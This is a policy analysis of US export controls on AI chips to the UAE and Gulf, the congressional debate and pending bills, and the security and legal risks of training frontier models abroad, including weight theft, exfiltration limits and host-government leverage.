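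Microsoft's investment in G42 prompted another letter that July. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, wrote to President Biden's national security adviser. They wanted an official intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese state before the deal moved to its second phase. The Japan Times (2024) reported that this phase would involve export-restricted chips and model weights. McCaul and Moolenaar accepted that the deal might go ahead, but only with much stronger safeguards. They also asked for a framework for deciding who could receive weights and chips, and how.

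Axios (2025) reported that by January 2025 the China committee's leaders had proposed specific tests. A country with a Chinese military base would get no advanced GPUs, and one that hosted Huawei's cloud infrastructure would face limits on access to the weights of closed models. These tests depend on the host country's relations with China, so a developer could not pass them by improving security at its site.

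Members of both parties objected to the May 2025 Gulf deals. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the China committee's senior Democrat, warned on May 13 that the chips could fall into Chinese hands, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025). Moolenaar wanted "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails", as The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* reported, but by June he was praising the UAE deal's potential. When the Commerce Department approved chips for Emirati and Saudi companies that November, Krishnamoorthi called the decision "an extraordinary national security mistake" in a statement from the House Select Committee on China Democrats (2025).

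Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a newer objection in August 2026, after BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5. She told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that every other country in the group belongs to at least one of the international agreements that coordinate export controls, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime (Senate Banking Committee). The UAE belongs to none and, she wrote, has not tried to join. Emirati officials had cited India, another Major Defense Partner, as a precedent for better treatment, but according to Warren, India belongs to at least one of these agreements.

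This is one of the stronger objections because anyone can check it without access to intelligence. The administration's usual answer, that the UAE helped in the war with Iran, doesn't address it. Warren asked Lutnick seven questions, including whether the Defense, State and Energy departments had analyzed the risks and whether anyone had studied Chinese military access to G42's chips. None was about model weights or where developers train their models.

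### Moving an industry offshore

The objection to offshoring applies even if no chips reach China. Five Democratic senators and two Democratic representatives raised it in a May 16, 2025 joint statement from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (2025). They argued that companies would build data centers in the Middle East that they would otherwise have built in America, and that the country could then depend on the Gulf for AI as it once did for oil.

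Three days later Warren, Chuck Schumer and six other Senate Democrats (2025) added that the deals would worsen a chip shortage at home. Nvidia had warned of a backlog for its newest processors until the end of 2025, so the senators expected Gulf orders to push American startups further down the queue. Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND estimated that a complete 5-gigawatt campus could hold up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. But BIS granted the first licenses under the deals only in October 2025, so the deals can't have taken many chips from American buyers during that shortage.

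A Gulf data center replaces an American one if the developer could have built in the United States, for example because it had power and a permit in Texas. If the developer couldn't have built there, the Gulf site adds capacity that would not otherwise exist. The Democrats' May statements contain no evidence about which is the case.

American voters may also make it harder to keep the industry at home. In the November 2026 elections, they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Warner himself introduced a bill in July 2026 to make data centers' tax benefits conditional on efficiency and sustainability standards. Such standards could raise the cost of building at home, though there are reasonable arguments for them.

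Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, joined Warren in July 2025 in urging the administration to limit offshoring and reinstate parts of the AI diffusion rule, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025). They agreed with critics that the rule was complicated and burdensome. But they feared that foreign subsidies would shift the "center of gravity" of AI training and deployment abroad, and they wanted a replacement rule to prevent that.

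### The claim that Emirati money bought the policy

On January 16, 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal reported the deal on January 31, 2026.

In May 2025, Warren, Schumer and their colleagues objected that Saudi and Emirati funds had recently bought the Trump family's cryptocurrencies, and that the president seemed to be the real beneficiary of the chip deals. CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) that MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

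The complaint grew after Trump reported in his June 2026 financial disclosure that he had received $263 million from the sale of the World Liberty stake. On July 10, the day BIS's new UAE rule took effect, Warren demanded that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify before the Senate Banking Committee. She also urged Congress to block any cryptocurrency bill that let the president's family keep profiting, according to *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). In June she had published a report that counted at least ten policy actions favorable to the UAE after Emirati investments in World Liberty.

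Kessler faced the accusation at a House hearing on July 14, where Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said the arrangement looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". Kessler replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump family members or World Liberty executives, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

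The dates fit the accusation but don't prove it. The Emiratis had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration, which also licensed some, and they asked again after the war with Iran began. CNBC noted that nothing in the July rule shows that the World Liberty dealings influenced it, though nobody would expect a regulation to record such an influence. Kessler's answer covers only his own conversations, not any instructions BIS received from the White House.

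*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that many have promised to investigate AI companies and chip exports, so Congress may soon learn more. A developer with a site in Abu Dhabi faces the risk that a later administration could treat the UAE's status as a favor and withdraw it. BIS granted that status by rule, without an act of Congress, and could remove it the same way.

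### Dissent inside the administration, and its public defense

Bloomberg reported at the time that some senior Trump administration officials wanted to slow down the May 2025 deals. They thought the safeguards against China were too weak and questioned whether it was wise to send so many chips out of the country. The Commerce Department issued guidance that week, and an official told Axios it meant any deal would need the department's approval (*Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025)).

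David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly defended the deals and said he was "genuinely perplexed" that any self-described China hawk could doubt their value. He argued that a security agreement and a policy of "trust but verify" could easily prevent diversion, because AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase. That is a fair point about whole racks of servers, which inspectors can count. But the hardware's bulk doesn't prevent someone in China from renting the chips remotely, or a thief from carrying out model weights on a few storage drives.

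Lutnick promised that the government would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they worked with approved operators, and he gave the American companies Google, Microsoft and Oracle as examples. BIS has since approved G42 and Core42 as well, so the promise allowed a wider range of operators than his examples suggested.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, argued that the partnerships would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region". Supporters of the deals also warned that if Washington refused, China would supply the chips instead. Warner and his colleagues called this false, writing that China made fewer chips in total than the deals offered and that its chips were worse.

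Their argument about numbers has weakened since then. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall article by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That is more chips than the UAE's reported annual quota of 500,000. But Huawei shipped them within China, and they may be much slower than Nvidia's, so the figure shows that Huawei is growing but not that it has enough good chips to spare for a Gulf campus. The supporters' argument is more convincing for ordinary cloud services than for a frontier training run, because an American developer would be unlikely to move its best model to Huawei chips if Washington kept Nvidia's out of the Gulf.

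### What the bills would require

Lawmakers have tried to turn some of these complaints into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. In early December 2026, House and Senate leaders cleared three chip bills for the final package, according to Eastland's Bloomberg article *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

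| Bill | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers must offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern | Passed the Senate in October 2025, but dropped from that year's final defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Advanced chips sent abroad must have location tracking or inventory monitoring | Cleared for the final defense bill |
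| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limits on Chinese companies' remote access | Cleared for the final defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS would gain explicit power over remote access to controlled chips | Not enacted |

The third bill cleared for the package, the MATCH Act, restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China and has little bearing on where anyone trains a model.

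The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, comes closest to addressing the complaint about chip shortages. Nvidia led the lobbying against it in 2025, with White House support. Warren's office counted the UAE among the countries of concern, so Emirati buyers would presumably have had to wait behind American ones for chips.

Banks and Warren also introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. Eastland describes it mainly as a measure against China, but its effect on the Gulf depends on which countries the final text covers. If it covers the UAE, the bill could stop new Nvidia chips from reaching Stargate UAE for 18 months. If it doesn't, mainly the remote-access provisions would affect an American developer there, and only if the developer shared the site with Chinese customers. Those provisions could also give BIS firmer legal authority for its November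 2026 remote-access rule.

The Chip Security Act would affect an American developer most directly, because it covers advanced chips sent abroad regardless of who owns them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, quoted in Townhall, called chip-tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has since weakened that objection by announcing at the end of November that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track where processors are. Tracking would help catch diversion, but a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it or what it is computing.

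The former congressman writing in Townhall opposes all three bills in the package. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and says foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. The comparison is a useful warning about rules that drive buyers elsewhere, but it applies less well to an American developer's own site, where a tracking requirement would add cost but give the developer little reason to switch to foreign chips.

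### Would any bill restrict where a developer trains?

These bills regulate who gets chips, who may use them remotely and whether BIS can find them. None would prohibit an American developer from training a frontier model abroad, though the AI OVERWATCH Act could indirectly prevent a run in Abu Dhabi by keeping the chips out.

In a letter on June 27, 2025, Moolenaar urged Lutnick to ensure that "all training of frontier models should take place within the United States" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He also wanted the resulting weights to stay "physically and legally under U.S. control". A strict reading of that condition could rule out even inference abroad, because a site needs the weights to run a model, while a looser reading might allow an American-run server hall in Abu Dhabi.

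The same letter proposes two limits on compute. Large American cloud companies could keep no more than 49 percent of their advanced compute overseas, and no country without a US defense treaty could host more than 10 percent of the global compute used to train frontier models. The first limit is almost the same as the 50 percent limit in the diffusion rule, which the administration had abandoned six weeks earlier. The 10 percent limit is harder to reconcile with the rest of the letter, since a country barred from hosting frontier training doesn't need an allowance for it. Moolenaar may have meant it as a fallback, or as a cap on clusters large enough for such training.

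The 10 percent limit could be loose or tight, depending on growth elsewhere. A full UAE campus with 2.5 million B200s, all used for frontier training, would stay within the limit only if the world total were equivalent to at least 25 million. Moolenaar did not explain how officials would measure that total, and developers rarely disclose how they divide their chips between training and inference.

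The new Congress could write limits like these into a bill, and the letters from Moolenaar and from Warren and Rounds suggest that it would get some votes from both parties. But Democrats alone will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

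## Are model weights easier to steal from a site abroad?

Moolenaar's demand that frontier weights stay under US control makes most sense if they are easier to steal abroad. They are probably no easier to steal over the internet, provided the developer builds and runs the foreign site as carefully as an American one. Location matters more when a thief has to reach the machines in person, and most when the host government steals the weights or helps someone else steal them.

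### What a thief could take

The finished weights are the obvious target for theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study behind most current discussion of the problem, focuses on them because they hold the results of all the computation, data and research that went into a model.

A training site holds checkpoints of the next release and models that will never be released. Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it trains "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". Unreleased models are also valuable because a thief gets them early. The think tank IAPS estimated in *After Mythos* (May 2026) that China's AI industry was seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If so, a Chinese company that stole a model on its release day would make up most of that gap at once. If it stole a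 nearly finished checkpoint three months earlier, it could have the model before American customers did.

Training code and methods are harder to protect than weights. Weights are a very large set of files that a developer can secure in a few places. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), methods are spread across source code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal some of them. A developer that trains abroad has to put its training code there, at least in executable form, but the engineers who wrote it can stay in California, along with much of the know-how.

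### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and 6 from national-security agencies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority against real targets. They also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a system can probably withstand.

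| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Some of the measures that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, a program against insider threats |
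| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Each of RAND's security levels includes the requirements of the levels below it. The diffusion rule would have required approved sites to meet FedRAMP High, but that is one of many items on RAND's list for SL4, so a site could have satisfied the rule without reaching SL4.

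RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a top priority. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed estimates of what would work. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

### Where developers stand now

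Developers rarely claim a particular level. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had implemented SL2, as its own safety framework recommended. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit industry group, informally estimated from her dealings with frontier developers that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. A 2026 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. Neither estimate is an audit or distinguishes between a developer's American and foreign sites.

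Anthropic's plans suggest that it considers its security unfinished. In 2025 it adopted a standard meant to protect model weights from theft. Its 2026 policy adds recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also set a goal of starting "moonshot" research projects to reach unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched them.

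The most detailed description of SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so work on buildings and chips that take years to design has to start now.

Under the draft, training takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. There the weights stay in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only software the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave must fit in one building. The rooms follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence, with no windows unless safety codes require them, shielding against stray radio signals, and two vetted people present whenever anyone is inside. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet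 staff well enough without government help.

An inference site may reach SL5, the top security level, sooner than a training site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design that companies could build today with proven technology, but only for running finished models. The design allows few connections, little physical access and no routine software changes. A government agency might accept those limits, but a training team would find them very hard to work with because it changes its software all the time.

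Official standards are further behind. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, examines threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for high-security data center standards. Speakers at a NIST (2026) workshop presented both the SL5 work and a RAND standard for SL3. If NIST finishes a standard, BIS could make it a condition of export licenses, which would give foreign sites a published requirement they now lack.

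### Which risks change with location

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centers outside the West will be "especially vulnerable to attacks". That seems right for some kinds of attack and doubtful for others.

**Network intrusion** depends little on where the building is. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have broken into critical American networks and stayed undetected for months or years. A foreign site does add long-distance links for the engineers who manage it from the United States, and a local telecommunications company carries part of that traffic, but good encryption protects it. The developer may also get less help from its own government. IAPS wants the National Security Agency to help detect threats at data centers that hold frontier weights, but the agency would probably share less with a site in a building that a foreign company owns.

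**Insiders** have caused security breaches at American companies too. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use its unreleased Mythos Preview model. They did not get the weights. A foreign site changes who can be recruited and how well the developer can check them. An American employer can't easily verify the past of a technician who has lived in four countries, and local law may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. But few people need to work in the server halls, and the researchers with the most access can stay in the United States.

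**Physical access** depends much more on location. The SL5 draft calls for guards or staff to answer an alarm within 5 to 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. A developer in Texas can call police who answer to American courts, while one in Abu Dhabi depends on Emirati police and perhaps on its landlord's guards. They may be just as good against an ordinary burglar, and a Gulf site can be very heavily guarded, but the developer still has to trust people it didn't choose and can't dismiss.

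**The hardware supply chain** is mostly the same everywhere. Western data centers also contain components made in China, which IAPS considers especially risky. G42 says it uses only Western hardware in its Emirati data centers, which would make them safer than some American sites in this respect. A foreign site does add a shipping route, local builders and local suppliers of power and cooling equipment. Inspecting parts on arrival reduces the extra risk from shipping but does little about flaws the chip's maker missed.

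Moving a site abroad changes the risk of compelled help most. Every government can order companies to cooperate, but a foreign site gives a second government that power over the developer's staff and suppliers. How much they could hand over depends on what they control. If the decryption keys are in the United States and the local staff can't obtain them, an order to those staff produces only encrypted files. An administrator who can log in to the running machines could hand over more than that, and so could the developer that employs them.

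Norway and Japan would share many of these disadvantages with the UAE, at least in principle. Such countries differ mainly in how likely their governments are to abuse their position, which no security level measures.

### When the host state is the thief

RAND's security levels are mostly designed for a foreign state trying to steal weights secretly from outside. RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. A site in such a country may therefore follow the SL4 list and still lack SL4 protection.

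A host government can combine hacking, recruiting staff and entering the building, take years over it, and use its control of visas, permits and the local telecommunications network to help. If it were suspected of a theft, the police responsible for investigating would work for it. RAND includes a military takeover among its 38 ways to obtain the weights, although a government that openly seizes a site raises problems well beyond theft.

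The warning about theft applies more to the UAE than to Norway, because the Abu Dhabi company DarkMatter spied on the UAE government's opponents. American agencies have also spied at home, but the members of Congress who object to sites abroad aren't worried that the US government will steal the weights.

The risk of losing American chips strongly deters Abu Dhabi from openly stealing a model, since the loss would include the chips it needs to run that model. The risk deters secret copying less, and it would deter both less if the American and Emirati governments fell out and Abu Dhabi expected to lose the chips anyway. There is no public evidence that the Emirati government has tried to steal a frontier model, but none of its advanced sites has operated long enough for that to prove much.

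### How fast the weights could leave

Size is the developer's main advantage. Nobody can memorize a terabyte, and moving one over a network takes time. Suppose a model has one trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in one byte. It fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and

time to copy = size in bits ÷ bits per second

At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a data center connection, sending the weights out takes about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days. A developer can therefore gain about three months to notice a theft by installing hardware that physically can't send data out faster than the lower speed. The limit holds even if an intruder has taken over every computer behind that hardware.

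Such a limit causes trouble for a training run that sends backups home, because a checkpoint is larger than the weights alone. The times below assume that the optimizer state and other records make a checkpoint ten times as large as the weights.

| Limit on outgoing data | Weights alone (1 terabyte) | Full checkpoint (10 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
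| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 2.5 years |

To send a new checkpoint to Texas every day, a developer would need a link of at least 0.93 gigabits a second. A thief could use the same link to copy the weights in 2.4 hours. If the link were limited to 1 megabit a second, the first checkpoint would arrive long after the run had finished.

Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by requiring large transfers out of an enclave to travel on encrypted physical drives. A ten-terabyte checkpoint fits on a few drives, so a courier could fly it from Abu Dhabi to the United States in a day or so. The U.S. copy would be older than one sent by cable, and the drives would have to pass through an airport that the host government controls. If the keys travel separately, a customs officer who kept a drive couldn't read it, but the developer would have to send another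 backup.

The same requirement nearly rules out splitting a run between countries. Epoch AI found that developers could spread training over sites thousands of kilometers apart if fast links connected them, but the SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. The draft suggests that sites might exchange updates once a day on physical drives, but calls the idea speculative. A developer may therefore have to choose between the best protection for its weights and the freedom to use power wherever it is available.

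RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Training is probably one of the easier cases, because researchers mostly need small amounts of data from the site, such as error rates and sample outputs. But limiting network traffic doesn't stop anyone from carrying a drive out of the building, so the site also needs to search people thoroughly as they leave.

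### Can the developer keep the host out?

Confidential computing is the most promising technical answer. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. A server in the United States can verify the chip's identity and check that it is running approved software before releasing the key. A technician in Abu Dhabi could then repair the machine without being able to read the weights.

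RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that encrypted computing was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production use. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found important gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the ordinary processor beside the AI chip. Commercial makers also don't claim that their products can withstand physical attacks on the hardware. This matters a great deal abroad, because a host government with access to the building and a good laboratory could carry out such an attack. For now, encrypted computing offers less protection against the host government than against a curious employee of the site's owner.

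Some people would prefer to let only Americans near the machines. Thiergart considers an all-citizen workforce impractical for frontier developers as a whole, because so many of their technical staff are foreign and US security clearances take too long. Requiring citizenship only in the server halls is more realistic. But keeping two people at one post around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees before holidays and sick leave. A large site would need that many Americans for every post, all willing to live in the Gulf on visas that the host can cancel. Americans can also be dishonest, so careful vetting and a rule that nobody works alone probably do more than a citizenship requirement.

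An American operator is easier to arrange, and Stargate UAE is supposed to have two. Such an operator answers to US courts and has a reputation to protect. Brookings expects the risks of a foreign site to depend partly on whether an American or a foreign cloud company runs it. But an American company's Emirati subsidiary has to obey Emirati law, and it can't keep the landlord away from the power and cooling systems unless the contract and the building's layout allow it.

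Inspection works best before the machines arrive. Inspectors can check the walls, test a sample of the chips and look for tampering, but they can't tell afterward whether someone copied a file. IAPS points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Stargate UAE may already have lost some of that advantage, because shielding is hard to add to a finished wall and Khazna had enclosed the first two buildings by August 2026, only five months after the SL5 draft appeared.

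None of these defenses replaces the others. RAND stresses that strong protection against hackers does not stop a bribed employee or protect a second, badly guarded copy of the weights. For a site abroad, the most useful combination is probably encrypted computing with the keys kept in the United States, an American operator with its own staff in the server halls, and a hard limit on outgoing data. That would make theft difficult for almost everyone except a determined host.

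### "American sites aren't secure either"

Defenders of foreign sites can fairly reply that no developer is known to have reached SL5 anywhere. If a Chinese intelligence service can already steal the weights from a site in Texas, moving them to Abu Dhabi may seem to add little risk.

This reply is strongest for network intrusion, where the developer's own software and habits matter more than the address. But a foreign training site rarely replaces the American one as a place where the weights are stored. The developer will want the finished model at home for research and for its American customers, so training abroad usually adds a location. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of theft in a year is 5 percent at home and 10 percent abroad, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one site loses the weights is then

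1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5 percent

That is almost three times the risk of keeping the weights only at home. Even if the foreign site were as safe as the American one, the risk would nearly double, to 9.75 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a second site in Ohio, so it supports keeping few copies as much as it supports keeping them in the United States.

Developers also have a reason to fix poor security at home, where the fixes are easier. A developer in Texas can ask the government to help vet staff, can build its own power supply, and doesn't have to wonder whether the building's owner answers to a foreign intelligence service.

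### Finished weights are already going abroad

The other good reply is that developers already keep finished weights at foreign inference sites. Even the diffusion rule would have allowed this in the UAE under certain conditions. Anyone who accepts this practice but objects to training abroad has to explain what further risk of theft a training run adds.

| | Inference site abroad | Training site abroad |
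|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Usually from about the release date | Often months before release |
| Models the developer never releases | Only if it chooses to send them | Whatever it trains there |
| Optimizer state, for continuing a run | Not needed | Present in every checkpoint |
| Training code and data | Not needed | Present |
| Normal outgoing traffic | Grows with the number of users | Small, apart from checkpoints |

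Training abroad adds most to the danger of theft when the developer is well ahead of its rivals. A thief at a training site could get the next model and the means to improve it further, while a thief at an inference site gets one that is already on the market and that competitors may soon match. The developer can also keep its strongest model at home and serve foreign customers with a smaller one, but a site that hosts its largest training run necessarily holds its best work.

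Outgoing traffic is the only row of the table in which training is easier to secure than inference. Suppose a million people are using a chatbot at once, and each receives 50 word fragments a second at four bytes each. The site then sends out 1.6 gigabits a second, enough to transmit the one-terabyte model in about 83 minutes. A limit low enough to protect the weights for months would prevent the site from serving those users. The SL5 draft acknowledges that its limits work only when the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that other sites need different controls. A training site that keeps its checkpoints in the building could restrict outgoing traffic much more tightly. This difference shrinks as reinforcement learning brings more inference into training, though most of that output can stay inside the site.

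A rival can imitate a released model without stealing its weights by sending it large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The imitation is usually worse than the original, but it is good enough for some purposes. Distillation requires only a customer account, so it makes no difference whether the chips are in Abu Dhabi or Ohio. Developers have to counter it by limiting and monitoring how customers use the model. A model still in training has no customers, so a rival who wants it has to get into the developer's systems or the building where they run.

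## What could a host government do to a run in progress?

A host government can gain power over a developer without stealing its model. It can slow a training run, ask for something in exchange for letting it continue, or stop it altogether. The milder steps are legal almost everywhere and look much like ordinary administration. Seizing a site is rare and would harm the host far more than those steps would.

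### Permits, power and taxes

Restricting visas is probably the easiest way for a host government to interfere with a run. Nearly 90 percent of the people in the UAE are expatriates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026), so most data center workers there need a residence permit, which the state can decline to renew. The UAE has used visas against a friendly country before. In 2010, after Canada refused extra landing rights to Emirati airlines, the UAE evicted Canadian forces from a base near Dubai and began requiring visas from Canadian visitors. Losing a few technicians wouldn't end a run, because engineers can manage most of it from another country, but broken machines would accumulate.

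A host government could stop a run faster by cutting off its electricity. Governments commonly have emergency powers over the grid, and even US treaty allies have used them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan ordered large users around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut their peak demand by 15 percent. In June 2021, the Chinese province of Sichuan told power companies to disconnect 26 cryptocurrency mines within days. A host in a dispute with Washington could claim a power shortage, and the developer might never be able to prove the claim false.

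Repeated power cuts can delay a run even if each one is short. Suppose the power fails for one hour a day. The cluster loses that hour, perhaps another hour to restart, and on average 15 minutes of work if it saves a checkpoint every half hour. That is 2.25 hours out of 24, so a 100-day run takes about 110 days. Backup generators would prevent this, but enough of them for a gigawatt site would amount to a power plant, which needs its own fuel and permits.

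A host can also wait until the site is finished and then change the terms. BTI's *Overview United Arab Emirates*, from a project that rates countries' governance, notes a new 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies. That tax follows an international agreement and isn't specific to AI, but a host can also tax a single industry. In 2023, Norway's parliament put an extra 25 percent tax on salmon farming and backdated it to January. A tax costs the developer money but doesn't delay the run, so it matters to a run mainly as a threat. Oil companies often ask for a stabilization clause, a promise that later laws won't change the deal, and a developer could ask for one too.

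### Orders to disclose data or open the model

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two grounds on which states claim authority over data centers: the territorial principle, under which a state governs what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle, under which it governs its own citizens and companies abroad. Both would apply at Stargate UAE, where Emirati law covers the building and everyone in it, and US law covers OpenAI and Oracle. An Emirati court could therefore order Oracle to hand over a checkpoint that the Commerce Department had forbidden it to give to foreigners, and Oracle would have to break one country's law.

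The UAE has had a similar concern about the United States. Semafor traces G42's security work to the CLOUD Act of 2018, which US authorities use to demand data stored abroad. Emirati officials saw the law as a loss of control over their own data.

Few institutions in the UAE could block such an order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can issue decrees on federal matters, and the Federal National Council can debate laws but not make them. The country's leadership appoints the Federal Supreme Court, whose verdicts in state-security cases are final. Abu Dhabi and Dubai also have special economic zones with their own civil and commercial courts. A lease could send disputes over rent or power prices to one of those courts, but the government could probably make a case there irrelevant by calling it a security issue.

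The closest Emirati precedent is the UAE's announcement in August 2010 that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services that October because it couldn't monitor the encrypted data. Three days before the deadline, the UAE said the services now complied with its rules. Neither side published what BlackBerry had changed. A developer facing a similar threat mid-run would have a strong reason to make a similar private deal.

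Britain made a comparable demand of Apple in early 2025, reportedly using the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 to order access to encrypted backups. The act forbids a company to reveal that it has received such an order. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users. The Trump administration said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, though press reports soon described a narrower one. The act covers communications, so it is a poor fit for a training cluster with no users. The case still shows that an ally with independent courts can make a secret demand, and that American pressure can lead it to reconsider.

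A host could ask for much less than the weights, such as test results before release or a version of the model with fewer restrictions for its security services. A company would find it easier to grant such requests than to refuse them if the host could also stop the run. The host could also put pressure on individual employees. In November 2018 an Emirati court sentenced the British doctoral student Matthew Hedges to life in prison for spying, and the president pardoned him five days later. His case had nothing to do with technology, but any company sending staff to the UAE would have to consider it.

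### Taking the site

International law lets a state take private property for a public purpose if it pays compensation and doesn't discriminate. The UAE's constitution and Saudi Arabia's Basic Law both require compensation.

Most of the precedents for a host government taking over foreign-owned assets come from the oil industry. In the 1970s Abu Dhabi negotiated a 60 percent stake in its main oil concessions, and the foreign companies stayed on as partners for decades. Venezuela acted more harshly in 2007, taking over oil projects belonging to ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips after both companies rejected new terms. Arbitrators awarded ConocoPhillips more than $8 billion twelve years later, in 2019.

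A seized data center may be more like a seized airliner than a seized oil field, because most of its value is in equipment that wears out and needs foreign parts. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia let its airlines keep more than 400 foreign-owned planes, worth about $10 billion. The manufacturers stopped supplying parts, but the airlines kept many of the planes flying for years.

Allied governments also take control of companies when they consider an industry vital. In April 2025 the British Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that let ministers run British Steel, which had a Chinese owner. That autumn the Dutch government used a 1952 statute to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. These cases show that a democracy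 can act quickly, and that the owner's home country can force the host to back down if it controls something the host needs. Neither case suggests that Britain or the Netherlands would treat an American developer this way.

An American developer would have trouble getting compensation through a treaty. Bilateral investment treaties typically protect investors against unlawful expropriation and let them take the state to international arbitration. The OECD's *Modernising the UAE's investment treaties* lists 96 that the UAE has in force, with partners including the United Kingdom, Japan, France and China, but it lists none with the United States, either signed or in force.

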